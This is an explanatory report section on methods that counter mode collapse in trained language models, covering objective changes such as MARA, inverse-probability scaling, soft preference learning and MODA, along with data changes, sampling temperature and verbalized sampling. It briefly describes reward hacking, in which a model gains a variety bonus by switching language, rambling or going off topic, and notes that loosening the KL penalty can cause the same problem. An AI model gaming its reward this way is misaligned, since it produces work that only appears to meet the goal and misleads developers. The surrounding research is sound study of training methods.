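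## Trials of ways to keep answers varied

Developers can try to keep answers varied by changing the training objective, the training data or the way they use the finished model. Changing the objective can in principle produce almost any spread of answers, but most trials of this approach used small models. The best evidence on large commercial models comes from trials of the easiest method, asking for several answers in one request.

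The simplest change to the objective is to loosen the KL penalty so that the model can explore more. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can raise the share of problems that a model solves when given many attempts, but it often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt. Developers usually estimate the penalty from the trained model's own answers. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, kept a penalty but computed it from the starting model's answers. These include answers that the trained model has stopped giving, so the penalty rises when the model drops them. On mathematics and database queries, success rose for both single and repeated attempts.

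### Equal shares for all good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues followed their analysis of the closed-form optimum with a remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It raises the reward of good but rare answers by exactly the amount that makes all good answers equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the answers above it, MARA takes the one most probable under the starting model as an anchor, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

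r(z) + β × log(p₀(z) / p₀(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward.

In the earlier geometry example, the starting model used coordinates 30% of the time and a classical argument 2% of the time, and ordinary training kept this 15-to-1 ratio. At β = 0.1, MARA leaves the reward for coordinates at 1 and raises the reward for the classical argument to 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or 1.27. At the new optimum, the model uses each method half the time and gets the problem wrong about 0.005% of the time.

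The bonus depends on how rare an answer is, whatever makes it rare. A rare, faulty argument that happens to reach the right number passes the check and gets a higher reward than a common, sound one. Unusual wording can also raise the bonus. If two 200-token answers have the same content but the tokens of one are on average 10% less probable, their log-probabilities differ by about 21, which adds 0.21 points to the less probable answer's bonus at β = 0.01. The threshold also removes differences in quality among answers that pass, so a joke that barely passes becomes as likely as the best one.

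GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the task of printing either 1 or 2. With ordinary training, the model nearly always settled on one number. In many MARA runs, it printed both about equally often and in the right format. For open-ended chat, they trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and scored its answers to new prompts with another.

| Model | Score on the other reward model | Variety of wording | Distance in meaning | Functionally distinct answers |
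|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, KL penalty reversed | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA did not visibly reduce quality, but much of the added variety was in wording. The answers differed in meaning about as much as after ordinary training, and less than the original model's answers did. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed penalty is clearly different. The results in drug design were similar. On one task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules and the usual method found 6,569, but MARA's molecules covered no more broad structural types.

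### Shares in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues argue that a model drifts towards one answer because training reinforces an answer more when the model already gives it often. Their remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's share of the current sample.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 16 times, 12 with coordinates and 4 with the classical argument. Dividing each solution's reward of 1 by its method's share of the solutions gives 1/0.75 = 1.33 for coordinates and 1/0.25 = 4 for the classical argument. The average is 2, so coordinates now score below average and the classical argument above it. Training moves probability to the classical argument until the two are equally common.

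In general, the process reaches equilibrium when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, instead of growing exponentially with it. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, all correct answers are then equally likely. With graded rewards, the average reward can fall well below the maximum. If one story earns 1 point and ten others earn 0.5 each, the best story appears only a sixth of the time, and the average reward is 0.58.

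Adding a constant to every score also changes the outcome. Answers scored 1 and 2 end up with shares of 33% and 67%, while answers scored 11 and 12 end up with 48% and 52%. The two pairs are equivalent in a Bradley-Terry reward model, where only the difference between scores matters. Inverse-probability scaling therefore suits automatic checks better than learned rewards.

On a small grid with four equally good goals, standard training reached only one of them, even with a bonus for randomness. Inverse-probability scaling reached all four and reduced the distance from the intended distribution by about 90%. On a four-dimensional version of the grid, the reduction was only about 30%. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse, with equal or better performance, in molecule design and on HypoSpace, a test in which a language model must find different hypotheses that fit the same observations.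 *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a related method, which trains the model to make the probability of each answer in a sampled group proportional to its reward.

A program can count the outcomes in all of Sinha and colleagues' tasks, but for essays someone must first decide when two texts give the same answer. If every text counts as a separate outcome, each makes up one sixteenth of a sample of 16, so the scaling has no effect.

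### A separate bonus for variety

The KL penalty keeps the model close to text that is probable under the starting model, and it also discourages the model from concentrating its probability. Slocum and colleagues separate these effects in a method called soft preference learning. A coefficient β sets the pull towards the starting model's text, and another coefficient, α, sets a bonus for spreading probability. The optimum becomes

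p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α)

In ordinary RLHF and DPO, α equals β. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that start out equally likely, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds that the model gives the preferred answer are about a million to 1 when α is also 0.1, about 1,000 to 1 when α is 0.2, and 4 to 1 when α is 1, the same as among the raters.

The starting model helps keep the text fluent, and a larger α also weakens its influence. If a garbled text is a million times less likely than a good one under the starting model, the factor p₀(y)^(β/α) reduces that ratio to 1,000 at α = 0.2 and to 4 at α = 1. Excluding bad text then depends almost entirely on the reward. This would help explain why Slocum and colleagues saw quality fall at high settings and got the best results somewhere between ordinary training and proportional shares. Noise in the ratings may be another reason,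 since raters disagreed on 37% of the training pairs and following the majority removes some of that noise.

One trial compared Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with soft preference learning against a DPO model sampled at different temperatures. Soft preference learning lost less quality for a given gain in variety. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept choosing the same name for the doctor. With α at twice β, soft preference learning varied the names and family relationships, and it produced far fewer non-words than DPO at a temperature of 1.4. It also solved more hard mathematics problems when allowed repeated attempts, which suggests that the model varied its methods too. But at the setting used for the stories, an 80/20 split among raters still becomes 99.9% to 0.1% in the model's answers, which is far from representing minority opinions.

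### Rewarding differences between answers

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method, MODA, that rewards variety directly. During training, the model answers each prompt under six different instructions, such as "You are role 3". Each answer gets a bonus based on its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five. Two near-copies therefore get almost no bonus, even if the other four answers are unusual.

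Rewarding a model for varied answers invites reward hacking, because the model can also vary them by switching language, rambling or going off topic. MODA deducts points for excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting, and it gives the bonus only to answers above a quality threshold. To set the threshold, a reward model scores five answers from the original model. The threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. For example, if the lowest score is 2, the average is 4, the highest is 5 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2.5. An answer can therefore earn the bonus even if it scores below the original model's average, although a separate quality reward discourages this.

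After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 before. Across four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, the distance in meaning between answers rose by 156% and the effective number of distinct answers by 94%. These two figures may somewhat overstate the gain in variety, since training rewarded much the same measure of distance, but the count of colours does not have this problem. The average score on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points, so there was no sign that the training reduced ability, though the quality reward may account for that rise.

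Users or developers can leave out the role when a question has only one right answer, and the model then answers as it normally would. This is an advantage over methods that change every answer.

### Choosing a mix of viewpoints

Two answers can differ greatly in meaning and still take the same side. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how the model's answers should be distributed along a scale between two opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. One AI judge identifies the prompts that involve these values, and another places the model's answers on the scale. Training then penalises the gap between the actual distribution and the target.

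If s is the weight of this penalty and the model gives each prompt its own mix, the optimal share of a viewpoint is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β+s)) × (target share)^(s/(β+s))

In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF gives odds of about a million to one. With a target of equal shares and s = 0.9, the odds fall to 4 to 1. The relative probabilities of answers within each viewpoint stay as RLHF left them, so the model keeps what it learned about expressing that viewpoint well.

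Dierking and colleagues ran only a preliminary test, in two settings, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix for another. The model adopted the rewarded side of the first value and moved closer to the target mix on the second.

The method measures the mix across all relevant prompts, because measuring it for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a target of equal shares by always answering questions about work from an individualist viewpoint and questions about family from a collectivist one. A user who asked the same question several times would get the same side each time. Dierking and colleagues argue that the overall mix matters more in real use. They leave to future work whether the method also preserves a model's ability to take a given side on request.

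### Changing the training examples

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied answers to take supervised fine-tuning examples from many models instead of one or two. They base this advice on their Olmo 3 results and did not test it in a new training run. They expect broader data to slow the loss of variety, but not necessarily to raise the final level.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written programs as well as on survey answers. Before fine-tuning, some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers and others wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning brought both groups closer to the human level, reducing variety in some models and increasing it in others, although some of the remaining variety may come from programs that don't work.

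They also proved that the chance of two model answers matching differs from the chance of two human answers matching by at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. If two human answers match 25% of the time and the divergence is 0.01, two model answers match between 15% and 35% of the time. This means people have four effective choices and the model has between about three and seven.

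A model can match how much people's answers vary and still get the proportions wrong. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% answer no, two answers picked at random match 58% of the time. The rate is also 58% for a model that answers yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time, although it has reversed the majority.

A developer may be content with a narrow default if the model can still give other views when asked. The recognition training by Dierking and colleagues, described earlier, largely restored this ability in Llama 3.1 models after a few updates. The training examples covered both sides, and none told the model to adopt a viewpoint. The result concerns choices between two options, so it does not show whether the models became better at arguing for the other side in prose.

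### Why a higher temperature does little

Raising the sampling temperature is the usual way to get more varied answers without retraining. Temperature T divides every gap in log-probability between possible next tokens. If one token leads another by a gap of g, it is e^(g/T) times as likely to be sampled.

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between options in stated proportions and found log-probability gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 between the two most likely tokens. With a gap of 14, the odds favour the top token by about 1.2 million to 1 at a temperature of 1, and by about 1,100 to 1 at a temperature of 2, the highest users can set. A 70/30 split at that gap would require a temperature of about 17.

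The text would stop making sense long before that, because raising the temperature evens out the probabilities at every token. Suppose a sensible word has a 99% probability at one point in a sentence, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the sensible word's probability falls to 66%, and at 2 it falls to 9%. A temperature high enough to change a collapsed model's choice of answer can therefore make the surrounding text incoherent. Soft preference learning is less prone to this because α acts on the probabilities of whole answers. It also keeps the most probable answer the most probable, which token-by-token temperature does not guarantee.

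### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who identified typicality bias in human ratings, also proposed a remedy that needs no training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They argue that a collapsed model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, whereas the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a list that reflects the variety in the model's original training text. The user can also ask only for answers with probabilities below a limit such as 10%, and lower limits produced more variety.

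In tests of poems, stories and jokes from commercial and open models, outputs differed in meaning 1.6 to 2.1 times as much with verbalized sampling as with single requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
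| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities made more difference to poems and stories.

The examples show changes in content as well as wording. Zhang and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". The three examples they print from single requests are all about a woman called Elara who disappears, leaving her partner behind. The three from verbalized sampling are about a friend's email, the last star in the universe going out and a DJ who collapses during a song.

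On simple questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", the models gave a wider range of correct answers and still made few errors. In creative writing, asking for five answers at once lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Asking larger models to reason first, or to produce their answers over several turns, raised quality instead. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

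Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the added variety was useful. They had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, then fine-tuned smaller models on worked solutions to them. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three benchmarks. Their average was 30.6% after training with problems from single requests, 34.3% with problems from lists and 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling. Rewordings of the same problems would probably not have helped this much.

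### Can prompting repair a collapsed model?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of a base model's variety verbalized sampling recovers, using poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model's poems scored 45.4% on a measure of how much they differed in meaning. After DPO, poems from single requests scored 10.8%, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. Verbalized sampling raised that share to 66.8%.

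Karouzos and colleagues appear to contradict this result, concluding that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but they tested a different intervention. They stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, which mostly failed to restore variety, and still asked for one answer at a time. Their experiment does not show what happens when the user changes the request, as Zhang and colleagues did. Training can leave a model with a narrow range of responses to one kind of request and a wider range to another.

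Neither study tested verbalized sampling on Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 versions that Karouzos and colleagues tested have 7 billion parameters, and the method may help them less than it helped the larger Tülu model. Even with verbalized sampling, Tülu lacked a third of the base model's variety. Some of that missing variety may be bad poetry, because the measure counts differences between poems regardless of quality.

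Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate survey respondents, giving each simulated person a short description and collecting one answer at a time. Jang and colleagues compared this with a single request for the whole distribution of answers, using 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The single request came closer to the real results, with an average total variation distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the simulated people. Even so, an average of 22% of the probability would have to move to different answers to match the survey.

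A single request also doesn't simulate individual respondents. For uses that need them, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the question between requests, which reduced the error of the simulated people by 21%. The added variation comes from the model's sensitivity to order and wording, so it can bring the totals closer to the survey's without making any simulated person more realistic.

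### Which spread of answers is right

Every measure aims at some distribution of answers, whether or not the developer has chosen it deliberately. Take the imagined survey on income inequality from earlier, in which the four answers were chosen by 55, 20, 15 and 10% of people. Suppose the answers start out equally likely, β is 0.1 and the reward model reproduces the survey exactly. The methods then aim at these shares:

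| Method | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.2 | 99.20% | 0.63% | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Inverse-probability scaling, lowest score set to 0 | 61% | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Inverse-probability scaling, lowest score set to 1 | 40% | 25% | 21% | 15% |
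| MARA, all four above the threshold | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A technical setting can determine how often a political view appears, even if nobody has discussed what a fair mix would be. Stance-distribution matching requires the developer to state the mix openly. With fine-tuning on human answers, the mix depends on the choice of whom to survey, and answers from a different country or decade would give different shares.

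Verbalized sampling relies on the model's own estimate of how likely each answer is, which may reflect how often that answer appears in its training text. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the figures closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. Such frequencies are a reasonable guide to what people write about but a poor guide to how many people hold an opinion, because some groups write far more than others.

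The right target also depends on the question. Giving each answer an equal share suits jokes, but where the evidence favours one answer, it would make a weak claim appear as often as a strong one, unless the quality threshold excluded the weak claim. Matching survey responses would not solve this problem, because a popular mistake would appear as often in the model's answers as in the survey.
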